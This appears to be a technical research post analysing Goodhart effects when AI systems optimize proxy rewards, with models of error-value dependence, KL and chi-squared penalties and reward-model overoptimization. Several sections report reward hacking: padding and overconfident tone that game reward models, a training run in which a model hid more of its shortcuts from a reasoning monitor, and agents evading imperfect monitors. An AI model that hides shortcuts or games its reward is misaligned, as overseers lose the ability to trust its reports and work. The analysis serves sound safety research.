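An extreme estimate deserves some belief only if extreme values were plausible to begin with. If plans with large errors can also have large effects, the case for ignoring very high scores is weaker than in GiveWell's model.

### When large plans tend to go badly

In the shared-scale model, plans of every size are worth zero on average. That is a substantive assumption. Large changes to a working hospital, economy or ecosystem may do more harm than good unless someone designs them carefully. To allow for this, let

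V = S·(Z₁ − k), X = S·Z₂,

where k is positive. The average plan of scale S is now worth −kS. Take Z₁ and Z₂ to have variance 1, so that value and error are equally spread out. A plan of scale S that scores u exceeds the average score for its size by u + kS, and half of that excess is real value on average. Its expected value is therefore

−kS + (u + kS)/2 = (u − kS)/2.

Of two plans with the same score, the larger is worse on average. A very high score also points to a large S. If S has a power-law tail, its expected value grows in proportion to the score, so the average V settles at a fixed multiple of u, and k determines whether that multiple is positive or negative. With Pr(S ≥ s) = 1/s³ and S at least 1, the results at high scores are:

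| k | Share of all plans with positive V | Average V at a high score u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50u |
| 1 | 16% | 0.23u |
| 1.64 | 5% | about 0 |
| 2 | 2.3% | −0.15u |
| 3 | 0.13% | −0.66u |

Harder selection keeps improving the outcome if more than about one plan in twenty is beneficial. If fewer are, it eventually makes utility fall without limit, even though the error has a bell-shaped distribution centered on zero at every scale.

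The damage sometimes appears only when selection is very strict. For k = 2, a plan picked at random is worth −3 on average. Plans with positive scores, about 8% of the total, average −1.0, so some selection helps. Those that score above 10, about one in 11,000, average −2.2. Selection does worse than a random pick only when it keeps fewer than about one plan in 27,000. At a threshold of 100, the average is −22. Rejecting every plan would yield 0, which is better than any of these.

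The same condition applies if the proxy omits something instead of adding noise. Neyman, in a later review of the post, argued that real measurements are mostly partial. A trial of malaria nets can measure the lives saved but not everything the survivors go on to do. Suppose that the proxy measures the foreseen effects, S·Z₁, exactly and that the unforeseen effects are worth −kS on average. If k is zero, the proxy is calibrated and high-scoring plans have high expected utility. With the same 1/s³ tail for S, high-scoring plans are harmful on average if k is above 1.6.

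Two of the earlier arguments can be restated as claims about k. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy assume that competent pursuit of goals unrelated to human preferences leads to much worse outcomes than acting without information, which means that k is large for powerful agents. Neyman thinks the best-looking speculative interventions are better than the best-evidenced ones, which would be unlikely if ambitious interventions usually backfired. Both could be right, because people have already filtered the charity proposals that reach an evaluator, whereas an AI system searching all possible actions would consider many that nobody has filtered. I think this makes the pool of candidates at least as important as the evaluator's errors. A carefully drawn-up shortlist could have a k near zero, while the space of all large changes to the world could have a k of 3 or more.

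Limiting the scale of plans prevents the unlimited harm. If no plan has a scale above 5 and k = 2, then kS is at most 10, so any score above 10 implies a positive expected value. Evaluators who can see a plan's scale can do better by ranking plans by u − kS instead of u, but they need an estimate of k, which the scores alone don't provide.

The best choice also depends on whether the evaluator wants a high average value or a small chance of a very high one. *On the optimal prediction of extreme events* (Bobbia and Stoev, 2026) describes the best way to predict whether an outcome will exceed a high target, given a forecast and the spread of its error. The method is to subtract the target from the forecast, divide by the spread, and choose the cases with the highest results. Suppose two plans both score 10, one with a scale of 1 and the other with a scale of 5, and k = 2. The small plan has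 an expected value of 4 and the large one 0. But the large plan has about a 0.2% chance of being worth more than 10, and the small one has practically none. Someone looking for breakthroughs would therefore choose the large plan, even though it is equally likely to be worth less than −10.

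## When correlation between error and value matters

In the shared-scale model, error and value are uncorrelated but dependent. Real errors may also be correlated with value, if better outcomes tend to be overrated more, or less, than worse ones. The simplest way to model this is to make value V and error X jointly normal, so that any dependence between them is linear. In that model, the covariance between error and value matters less than one might expect, because it depends partly on the proxy's units. In other models, the correlation between proxy and value is a poor guide to the effects of strong selection.

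### Jointly normal value and error

Let V and X have mean 0, variances a and b, and covariance c, whose size is less than √(ab). The proxy U = V + X has variance a + b + 2c, and its covariance with V is a + c. For jointly normal variables, the average of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance, so

E[V | U = u] = u(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With c = 0 this is the independent case. With c = −b the slope is 1, which is Berkson error.

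If a + c is positive, we can multiply U by a/(a + c), which makes the proxy's error uncorrelated with V. If the variables are jointly normal, the error is then also independent of V, so the rescaled proxy is true utility plus independent normal noise.

For example, suppose a judge marks essays with an error X that is independent of their true quality V, and an administrator then doubles every mark. The new error is 2(V + X) − V = V + 2X, which is correlated with V even though the judge hasn't changed and the essays are in the same order. As with the halved ratings earlier, threshold selection keeps the same essays once the threshold is doubled too.

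Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the average V of outcomes scoring above m grows in proportion to m, with the slope given above. They assume that V has a larger variance than X (a > b), a stronger condition than necessary, since the average rises whenever a + c is positive. Their assumption guarantees this because c is at least −√(ab), which is greater than −a when a > b.

They call this case "benign" Goodhart because V keeps growing while the correlation between U and V among the selected outcomes goes to zero. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, the correlation is 0.89 among all outcomes and 0.53 among the top 1%. It falls because the top outcomes have nearly equal U, so differences in U explain little of the remaining variation in V. This is less worrying than it seems, because each extra unit of U still increases V by 0.8 units on average.

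Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude from this result that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when value and error are both light-tailed. This holds for jointly normal variables but not for light-tailed variables in general. In the examples where a normal error has the largest variance at bad outcomes, both variables are light-tailed, yet selection can do worse than chance.

If a + c is negative, no positive rescaling helps. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra unit of V lowers the error by 1.5 on average, so the score falls by 0.5. This could happen if raters disliked unwelcome truths. The slope is −0.5/2 = −0.25, and the top 1% of outcomes by score have an average V of −0.94.

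This case also refutes Theorem 4 as printed, and more thoroughly than the earlier counterexample, in which optimization left V unchanged. Weighting outcomes by exp(U/β) changes the average of V by Cov(U, V)/β = −0.5/β. The average of V therefore goes to minus infinity as β goes to zero, even though both variables are light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U is continuous.

Comparing this proxy with V on a few hundred outcomes would show that the two are negatively correlated. When a proxy and V are jointly normal, the expected value of V changes at the same rate at every proxy score. Optimization therefore can't turn a good proxy into a bad one, and an ordinary sample is enough to reveal a harmful one.

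### Whether negative covariance helps

At a given score, a negative covariance looks better than a positive one. Majka and El-Mhamdi note this, and list negative covariance as good for the average V above a threshold but bad for the correlation among the outcomes that pass. For a = 1 and b = 0.25, the comparison depends on how we measure selection:

| Covariance c | Average V per unit of score | Correlation of U and V | Share scoring above 3 | Average V of the top 1% |
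|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1 in 3,800 | 2.31 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1 in 270 | 2.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 1 in 86 | 2.52 |

A negative covariance narrows the spread of scores, because the error partly cancels the value. A score of 3 is then rarer and indicates a higher V on average. This doesn't help a committee with a fixed number of places, which takes the top 1% whatever their scores are. The average V of that top 1% is the correlation between U and V times 2.67, the average of the top 1% of a standard normal variable, so a positive covariance gives the committee a higher average V.

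The correlation also determines how much V improves under a KL budget. If the KL divergence is D, the average V rises by the correlation times √(2D) standard deviations. With a budget of 2, the gains for the three covariances are 1.73, 1.79 and 1.89 standard deviations.

The advantage of positive covariance isn't a general rule. As c falls from −0.25 toward its limit of −0.5, the correlation climbs back toward 1, because X gets closer to −V/2 and U gets closer to V/2, a perfect proxy at half scale. The lowest correlation is at c = −b, where the proxy is calibrated. The best straight-line prediction of V from U has an average squared error of a(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation, and it can't do worse than using U itself, whose average squared error is b. Hence

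ρ² ≥ 1 − b/a.

This holds for any distributions with finite variances, provided b is less than a. If the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of V, the correlation is at least about 0.87, however the two depend on each other. If the variance of the error exceeds that of V, this lower bound no longer applies. For example, with a = 1 and b = 4, changing c from −2 to 2 raises the correlation from −1 to 1.

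### Dependence that rescaling can't remove

Majka and El-Mhamdi's other result concerns an exponential V and an error that tends to be larger for worse outcomes. As described earlier, V falls to its minimum of zero as the threshold rises, and it does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. A short derivation explains both facts. In the version where the smallest possible error is 1, the error at V = v satisfies

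Pr(X ≥ x | V = v) = exp(−v(x^α − 1)),

and a larger α means a lighter tail. Multiplying by the density of V, exp(−v), gives exp(−v·x^α). So among outcomes with errors above x, V is again exponential, with a mean of 1/x^α. The share of outcomes with errors that large is also 1/x^α. Since V is tiny for these outcomes, their scores are almost all error, and the average V above a threshold t is about 1/t^α.

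At a threshold of 100, the average V is 0.01 with α = 1 and 0.0001 with α = 2. The averages differ only because a fixed threshold is stricter when the tail is lighter. The error for α = 2 is the square root of the error for α = 1, so a threshold of 100 with α = 2 is like a threshold of 10,000 with α = 1.

Here, average V falls even without extreme selection. With α = 1, about a tenth of outcomes score above 10, and their average V is about 0.12, compared with 1 for the whole pool. A committee that examined its top tenth would therefore see the problem.

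The counterexample of Kwa and colleagues is harder to spot. Its error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The limit of the average V is 1, not 0 as printed.

At a high score u, an outcome is either truly worth u or lies in the band and had a lucky error. The density of the exact outcomes falls like exp(−u²/2), and that of the lucky ones only like exp(−u²/8), so the lucky ones dominate. Among them, the density of V is proportional to

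exp(−v²/2)·exp(−(u − v)²/8),

which is proportional to exp(uv/4 − 5v²/8). Once u exceeds 5, this increases all the way across the band, because an outcome worth 1 needs a smaller error than one worth 0. The curve gets steeper as u rises, and V piles up against the upper edge at a distance of roughly 4/u.

| Score u | Average V if only the band has error | Average V if the same error applied everywhere |
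|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 20 |

A limit of 0 would be correct if the error in the band had a power-law tail. Small differences in the required error would then hardly matter, so every part of the band would keep its original share. Because the band is symmetric around zero, the average would then be 0.

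The mistake doesn't affect the example's point that utility stays bounded. If the error were independent with variance 4, V would grow without limit, at a fifth of the rate of the score. Removing the error from the best outcomes prevents this, because error can then raise the scores of mediocre outcomes but not of the best ones. The example is not catastrophic, however, since V's limit is one standard deviation above its starting value.

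Variances and covariances don't show any of this. The error has variance 2.73 and zero covariance with V, so the formula for jointly normal variables predicts an average V of 0.27u at a score of u. At a score of 10, that gives 2.7, but the true average is 0.56.

### A weaker condition than independence

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* ends with a link to a prediction market on whether anyone would strengthen its theorems or prove something about errors that depend on value. Majka and El-Mhamdi have since proved results about such errors, but their jointly normal case reduces to independence, and their other case covers a single family of distributions.

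The original proofs work under a weaker assumption. Let g(v) = Pr(U ≥ t | V = v) be the chance that an outcome worth v passes the threshold t. Suppose g never decreases as v increases, so better outcomes are at least as likely to pass as worse ones. Selection then shifts weight toward higher values, so E[V | U ≥ t] ≥ E[V]. Optimization therefore can't do worse than chance on average, even if the error depends on V.

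For V to grow without limit, as in Theorem 6, mediocre outcomes must also become negligible. This happens if, for every level of V, there is a higher level such that the chance of passing at the lower level, divided by the chance at the higher level, goes to zero as t rises. With independent heavy-tailed error, as in Theorem 5, better outcomes are still at least as likely to pass, but this ratio goes to one, so selection neither helps nor harms in the limit.

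The condition has the advantage of depending only on which outcomes pass, so any rescaling of U that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. For jointly normal variables, it holds exactly when a + c is zero or more.

It fails in the harmful examples. In the vanishing-error example, an outcome worth 0 has a 2.3% chance of scoring above 4, an outcome worth 1 has a 6.7% chance, and an outcome worth 2 has no chance. In the coin-flip example, an outcome worth −10 has a 50% chance of scoring above 50, and an outcome worth 10 has no chance.

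Developers could check the condition at moderate thresholds by sorting answers by quality and counting how many in each group score highly. But the condition has to hold at the thresholds that optimization reaches, where there may be no data. It also excludes cases of clever manipulation, because a terrible plan that deceives its judge is more likely to get a very high score than an honest, mediocre one.

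### What the separate distributions leave open

Many of the theorems put conditions on the tails of V and X, and Kwa and colleagues tried to check them by sampling scores from reward models. These samples measure only the distribution of U. Even someone who knew the exact distributions of U and V, but not their joint distribution, could say little about how selecting for high U affects V.

Selecting the top fraction p of outcomes by score gives the best p of all outcomes if the proxy ranks them perfectly, and the worst p if it ranks them backwards. Both cases, and anything in between, are consistent with the same distributions of score and value. The possible range of the average value after selection widens as selection gets stricter. For a standard normal V, the average can lie anywhere from −1.75 to 1.75 for the top 10% and from −2.67 to 2.67 for the top 1%.

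In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, where V is exponential with mean 1, the top 1% of outcomes by proxy have an average V of about 0.01. This is close to the bottom of V's range, since the worst 1% of outcomes average 0.005.

The tail of U is also weak evidence about the tail of the error, because U can be light-tailed while X and V are both heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but call it unusual and don't expect it in practice. It may be more common than they think. The investor who scored start-ups by their expected return, for example, could give scores in a moderate range while the actual returns, and therefore the errors, had a heavy tail.

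### What a known correlation guarantees

Knowing the correlation between U and V narrows the range. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is positive under the base policy, which excludes the jointly normal example with a slope of −0.25. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

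"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" describes a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when the self-driving cars optimized the proxy, they blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved quickly while everyone on the ramps waited.

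Their theorem gives a lower bound on true reward for any policy π that does only things the base policy sometimes does. It measures how far π has moved by the chi-squared divergence χ², the average of π(x)/π₀(x) − 1 under π. With gains in standard deviations under the base policy,

gain in V ≥ (1/r)·(gain in U − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

The proof standardizes U and V to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, so U − rV has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from π₀ to π changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Therefore the gain in U minus r times the gain in V is at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

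Keeping the top fraction p multiplies the probability of every surviving outcome by 1/p, so χ² = 1/p − 1. For normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.9, the guarantee is:

| Share kept | χ² | Gain in U | Guaranteed gain in V | Gain in V if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 9 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| Top 5% | 19 | 2.06 | 0.18 | 1.86 |
| Top 1% | 99 | 2.67 | −1.86 | 2.40 |

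At the top 10%, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees an improvement, whatever the dependence looks like. By the floor on the correlation derived earlier, a developer could rely on this if the variance of the error is at most 19% of the variance of V. Beyond about the top 4%, an improvement is no longer guaranteed. At the top 1%, the same correlation guarantees only that the result is at most 1.86 standard deviations worse than the base policy, which is not much better than the 2.67 possible when the correlation is unknown. Guaranteeing an improvement requires a correlation above 0.96 at the top 1% and about 0.9992 at the top one in 10,000.

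The bound is at most slightly too pessimistic. Suppose U is standard normal and equals V, except that it overrates the 1% of outcomes with the highest U by 4.4. The correlation between U and V is 0.90, but the average V of that top 1% is about 1.7 standard deviations below the overall average. If U and V were jointly normal with the same correlation, it would be 2.4 standard deviations above. A correlation of 0.9 therefore doesn't determine whether selecting the top 1% by U raises or lowers average V.

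The theorem also requires the true correlation, which rare failures barely affect. The smile-counting proxy has a correlation of 0.9999 with happiness, but a sample without any dummy worlds would give exactly 1. The theorem would then imply that every gain in the proxy is a real gain.

Limiting chi-squared divergence does rule out the policies in Theorem 1. The earlier example had a KL divergence of only about 0.003, but its χ² is about ten billion, because it is 10¹⁴ times as likely as the base policy to give answers with rewards above a million. No policy can raise the average of U by more than √χ² standard deviations. So if U has finite variance, limiting χ² also limits the proxy reward, even when U is heavy-tailed. If the tail is at least as heavy as 1/x², the variance is infinite and this bound no longer applies.

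Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend maximizing the proxy minus a multiple of √χ². Any policy that makes their lower bound positive must improve true reward. But for every r between 0 and 1, they construct a case in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, yet no policy makes the bound positive. They also construct cases for every r in which maximizing the bound gives the best possible policy.

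For agents that act over many steps, the divergence has to cover the situations the agent reaches as well as its choices in each one. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing divergence in choices alone can't guarantee an improvement, because small changes accumulate. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, a policy that saved money by giving slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

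Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on flawed proxies in five settings. Without a penalty, all five ended up below the base policy on true reward. In the four settings with many steps, a chi-squared penalty on the situations visited raised true reward above the base policy's. The fifth was a chatbot experiment in which a larger reward model stood in for true reward. There the base policy scored 16.4 and unpenalized training scored 9.2. The best chi-squared penalty reached 16.9 and the best KL penalty 16.8, a difference within the variation between runs. These figures are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer who can't observe true reward couldn't choose it that way.

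## How optimization itself makes error and value dependent

The guarantees so far are based on how error and value relate under the base policy, but developers deploy the optimized policy. Optimization changes which outcomes occur, so it can make error and value dependent even if they were independent before.

Some of this dependence is harmless. When we keep only high-scoring outcomes, error and value become negatively correlated among them, even though neither affects the other. The harmful kind comes from training, which can move a policy to outputs unlike any the reward model learned from. On those outputs, whatever raises the score may also lower the value.

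### Negative correlation among selected outcomes

Suppose true utility V and error X are independent standard normal variables, and we keep the 1% of outcomes with the highest proxy value U = V + X. Among these, the correlation between V and X is −0.82, because an outcome with a mediocre V is kept only if its error is large, while one with a high V can be kept with a smaller error. Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox.

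To get the figure, let D = V − X. The sum U and the difference D are independent, and each has variance 2. Selecting on U reduces its variance from 2 to 0.19 and leaves the variance of D at 2. Since V = (U + D)/2 and X = (U − D)/2,

Cov(V, X) = (0.19 − 2)/4 = −0.45 and Var(V) = Var(X) = (0.19 + 2)/4 = 0.55,

and −0.45/0.55 is −0.82.

| Share kept | Correlation of V and X | Average V |
|---|---|---|
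| All | 0 | 0 |
| Top 50% | −0.47 | 0.56 |
| Top 10% | −0.71 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | −0.82 | 1.88 |
| Top 0.01% | −0.90 | 2.80 |

Among the selected options, the correlation between error and V approaches −1 as selection gets stricter, while the average V keeps rising. A committee that studied only its shortlist would find that the weaker scientists on it had the most inflated citation counts. This wouldn't mean that the shortlist was a bad idea, because selecting by citations would still have raised the scientists' average quality.

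The correlation between V and the proxy U is more informative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than V's, U and V are negatively correlated among the top values of U. They describe maximizing the proxy as harmful in this case, but the harm is relative to milder selection, since with independent error even the strictest selection is no worse than no selection.

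### The KL-penalized optimum preserves independence

With λ = 1/β, a larger λ means stronger optimization. As in the argument that repairs Theorem 4, the weight exp(λU) is the product of exp(λV) and exp(λX), so if V and X are independent under the base policy, they remain independent at every λ.

In the example with standard normal variables, V and X each end up with mean λ, variance 1 and zero correlation. At λ = 1.88, the average value and average error are the same as among the top 1%, but the correlation is 0 instead of −0.82. The KL divergence is also lower, at 3.6 instead of 4.6. Two policies can therefore have the same average value and error but very different correlations between them.

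If V and X can take any value, only an exponential reweighting of outcomes by their score keeps them independent. Best-of-N selection, for example, makes them negatively correlated, much as a threshold does.

### When utility starts to fall

The exponential form also gives an exact condition for when further optimization starts to lower true utility. It doesn't require independence. The average V at strength λ is

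E_λ[V] = E₀[V·exp(λU)] / E₀[exp(λU)],

where E₀ is the average under the base policy. Differentiating with the quotient rule gives

dE_λ[V]/dλ = E_λ[VU] − E_λ[V]·E_λ[U] = Cov_λ(V, U).

The average of V changes at a rate equal to the covariance of V and U under the current policy. Since U = V + X, this equals Var_λ(V) + Cov_λ(V, X). Average utility therefore starts to fall exactly when Cov_λ(V, X) drops below −Var_λ(V). The derivation needs only tails light enough for these averages to exist.

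If V and X are independent, their covariance is zero at every λ and the rate equals the variance of V, so utility always rises. A negative covariance slows the rise, and reverses it only if each extra unit of V comes with an average drop of more than one unit in X. This requires X to vary more than V under the current policy, because the magnitude of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. In the top 1% of the earlier example, the covariance is −0.45 and the variance of V is 0.55, so a little more optimization starting from those outcomes would still raise V.

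The smile-counting example, in which one outcome in a million is a dummy world that scores 10 but is worth −2, shows how a negligible dependence can grow. Under the base policy, the correlation between error and value is −0.002. This is what happens as λ rises:

| λ | Share of dummy worlds | Cov(V, X) | Var(V) | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | −0.00002 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.013% | −0.004 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
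| 1.0 | 1.3% | −0.47 | 1.10 | 0.96 |
| 1.1 | 3.2% | −1.14 | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 7.3% | −2.61 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| 1.5 | 51% | −10.5 | 3.5 | −0.30 |

Utility peaks just after λ = 1.1, when dummy worlds make up less than 4% of outcomes and the KL divergence is only about 0.9. The policy was bound to reach this point, but an ordinary sample of base outcomes would not have revealed it.

The condition is easier to check than the conditions on tails, because developers who can measure true utility on a sample of the current policy's answers can directly estimate the covariance between true utility and reward. Evolutionary biologists use almost the same formula, the Price equation, to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. In related work, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's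 traits more common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

The formula assumes that optimization can raise or lower the probability of each outcome separately. Training a neural network can't do this, because each step changes weights that the network uses for every answer. Making one answer more likely therefore also changes the probabilities of many others.

### Selecting answers and changing them

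*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, gives an example of causal Goodhart. Suppose longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model may learn to reward length, and optimization then produces longer answers that are no better.

Suppose an answer's true value V is its informativeness, which has a standard normal distribution, and its length, measured relative to a typical answer, is V plus independent standard normal wordiness. A reward model that sees only length and fits ratings by least squares will score each answer at half its length. This proxy is calibrated, so the top 1% of the base policy's answers by score have an average score and an average V of 1.88.

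Now suppose that training makes the model pad every answer by 3.77 units. The average score is again 1.88, but the average V is still 0. If padding also wastes the reader's time, the average V falls below 0.

The earlier guarantee for calibrated proxies doesn't apply here because it covers only reweightings that depend on the score alone. Padding changes the relationship between score and value. A base answer that scores 1.88 is worth 1.88 on average, but a padded answer with the same score is worth 0.

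In this example, padding has a KL divergence of 7.1, about twice the 3.6 needed to reach the same average score by reweighting. The exact KL-penalized optimum would therefore favor informative answers. But gradient descent doesn't necessarily find that optimum, and writing longer answers may be much easier to learn than writing more informative ones. This could be one reason why reinforcement learning moves further from the base model than best-of-N selection does for the same amount of optimization.

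A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* made the same point, arguing that optimization differs from conditioning because "causation is not correlation". This commenter also imagined judges marking down machine-written papers, so that a machine has to earn its ratings another way.

A reply classed this as extremal Goodhart, arguing that very high scores always involve a shift to unfamiliar outcomes. The commenter answered that the score doesn't have to be high. The length example supports the commenter, because if every answer gains one unit of padding, even answers with average scores are overrated by half a unit.

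Another commenter asked why assume that training behaves like conditioning. One of the post's authors replied that this was the natural null hypothesis, because optimization and overoptimization happened at the same relative rate under both methods in the experiments by Gao's team. The author added that gradient descent has its own biases, but that someone would have to engineer them to favor value over error.

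Similar curves can't show that training only selects. Gao's team wrote that in their experiments causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart, in which selection picks up lucky errors.

*On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2025) concludes that a model trained on causally related data, without taking the causal structure into account, ends up with a proxy that diverges from the true goal. The paper describes three structures that lead to this divergence. One is ordinary confounding, where several variables share a common cause, as when informativeness affects both length and quality. The others are a new structure called "mirror confounding" and a cascading one adapted from earlier work.

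The effect of optimizing against a reward model depends largely on whether the features it relies on cause quality or only accompany it. If it rewards correct steps in a proof, a policy that produces more correct steps writes better proofs. If it rewards the confident tone that usually goes with correct proofs, the policy can copy the tone without writing better proofs. Both reward models could be equally accurate on the original answers.

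*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly argues that an agent whose earlier actions affect what it later observes needs a causal model to separate the effects of those actions from everything else going on.

### Why high error might mean low value

Kwa and colleagues suggest that overoptimization happens because policies optimized for high error activate features of the reward model that are undesirable according to true utility. They don't know why high-error answers have low utility, and call for more research.

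A simple model shows how this could happen without heavy tails. Let A be the quality of an answer's content and f be how confident the answer sounds. Under the base policy, f is independent of A and has a standard normal distribution. Each unit of confidence adds one unit of error to the score. Confidence does not reduce V up to f = 3, but each unit beyond that misleads readers and reduces V by half a unit. Only about one base answer in 740 has f above 3, so error and value are almost exactly independent before optimization.

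Suppose that training has pushed nearly all answers past f = 3. An extra unit of confidence still raises the score, by half a unit, and it lowers V by half a unit. The covariance of V and U is now

Var(A) − ¼·Var(f).

If both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.75 and utility is still rising, because better content outweighs the extra confidence. Once the policy reliably writes the best content it can, Var(A) might fall to 0.1, which makes the covariance −0.15. Utility then starts to fall, even though the reward model and the way people judge answers haven't changed.

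In this model, utility would never fall if confidence raised the score but had no effect on V. Kwa and colleagues similarly suggest building reward models whose errors are orthogonal to human preferences, so that people would be mostly indifferent to those errors.

The KL penalty keeps the policy away from the strangest outputs. Kwa and colleagues used an automated search to find strings of tokens that one reward model scored highly. The base model would write the highest-scoring one with a probability of roughly e^(−1340). A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the base model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. Padding and overconfidence add far less KL divergence because they are already common in human writing.

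### Training on written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes a real case of this kind. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. To estimate the effect of training a model directly on this reasoning, Google analyzed an existing run that had done so.

Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while solutions with the characteristics of reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

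If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the beginning there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned ones would have seen a modest improvement even though the total rose.

Mentioning a shortcut is an effect of taking one, and at first it was a reliable sign. Training on the reasoning made it less reliable. If one solution in ten involved a shortcut, about 1.2% of the solutions with clean-looking reasoning would have involved one at the start of training, and 5% by the end. Judging solutions by whether their reasoning looked clean therefore came to overrate the ones that cheated, so the error in this measure became more closely tied to low value as training went on.

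In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the decline. It is less clear that this training caused the rise in shortcuts, since reinforcement learning can increase them anyway. The run was small and not part of any production model.

The results don't show whether the model learned to conceal its shortcuts. Some went unmentioned from the start, and training could have produced the final figures just by making each unmentioned shortcut about 4.5 times as likely relative to each mentioned one. Either way, the result is the same for someone who relies on the reasoning.

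### What refitting the reward model can repair

Developers can collect new ratings on the current policy's answers during training and refit the reward model. This changes the proxy instead of limiting the policy, and it can correct much of the proxy's error.

If the refitted proxy is calibrated under the current policy, the average true utility V at each proxy score U equals that score, so Cov(V, U) = Var(U). Since variance is never negative, the next small step of reweighting raises average utility, unless every answer gets the same score, in which case utility stays the same.

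Refitting also catches failures that become common gradually. In the smile example, a sample of 10,000 outcomes at λ = 1 would contain about 130 dummy worlds, and utility would not yet have peaked. If optimization went slowly enough for developers to rate new outcomes at that stage, they could correct the score before any harm was done.

A refitted reward model can still be exploited if it measures only length. Suppose the developers in the length example refit on an equal mix of original and padded answers. An answer of length 3.77 used to score 1.88 but now scores 0.05, because nearly all answers that long in the new data are padded. However, an answer of length 7.54 now scores 1.88, because only very informative answers are that long in the new data. A policy that doubles its padding therefore gets the same reward as before, and V is still 0. Each further round of refitting raises the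 length needed to exploit the model. A reward model that used the content as well as the length would fix this.

The raters also have to recognize the problem. If padded answers impress them, new ratings will reinforce the mistake. Similarly, a model trained against a monitor may learn to produce the failures that the monitor misses. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes an agent that earns rewards for completing tasks and penalties when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking safety rules. Breaking the rules increases the agent's expected total reward if the added task reward exceeds the expected penalty.

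For example, suppose the penalty is 1.25 times the gain from a shortcut, and the monitor catches exactly the shortcuts that the model mentions. If the model mentions 88.8% of its shortcuts, Google's starting figure, the expected penalty is 1.11 times the gain, so taking a shortcut is a net loss on average. At the final figure of 63.6%, the expected penalty is 0.80 times the gain, so taking a shortcut is a net gain. Baum argues that more training can make an agent better at evading the monitor, and that improving the monitor helps but doesn't remove the underlying incentive.

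Gao's team left deliberate manipulation of the proxy out of their analysis because the models they trained in 2022 weren't capable of it. They warned that their scaling laws might break down once models became capable of it. Refitting the proxy to new ratings has the same weakness, because a capable enough policy could influence those ratings too.

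## What experiments show about the dependence

Most experiments can't show whether the errors of real reward models depend on true utility in a harmful way. They report only how average reward changes as optimization proceeds, and an average doesn't show which outputs have which errors.

### What a test needs

A direct test of the dependence requires scoring each output with both the proxy U and a gold reward (a trusted stand-in for true utility V) on a common scale. The outputs must come from the base policy and from several stages of training, because optimization can change the dependence.

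The common scale matters because classical and Berkson error differ in two regression slopes. Suppose signal and noise both have variance 1. Under classical error, U = V + noise, so the best straight line for predicting U from V has slope 1, and the best for predicting V from U has slope 0.5. Under Berkson error, V = U + noise, so the two slopes are swapped.

| Type of error | Slope of U on V | Slope of V on U | Product of the slopes |
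|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Berkson | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The product of the two slopes is the squared correlation, so we can't use the correlation to distinguish classical error from Berkson error. We can't use the slopes either if the unit of U is arbitrary, because halving every score under classical error produces exactly the Berkson row.

The slopes alone can't establish independence, so a researcher also has to check whether the error has the same spread and shape at every level of V. The researcher can sort the outputs by gold reward, divide them into ten groups, and compare the standard deviation of the error and the frequency of very large errors across the groups. Under independence, both should be similar in every group. The researcher can then sort the outputs by proxy score and compute the average gold reward of the top 10%, 1% and 0.1%. If the largest errors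 belong to bad outputs, the average will fall as the selected fraction shrinks.

The outputs must not have gone through selection on the proxy first, because selection by itself makes error and value negatively correlated.

Imperfect gold rewards cause two further problems. If the gold reward has its own random error, with a quarter of the variance of V, the slope of U on gold drops from 1 to 0.8, and independent proxy error appears to decrease as outputs get better. Errors that the proxy and the gold reward share cancel when we subtract one score from the other, so the measured error is too small.

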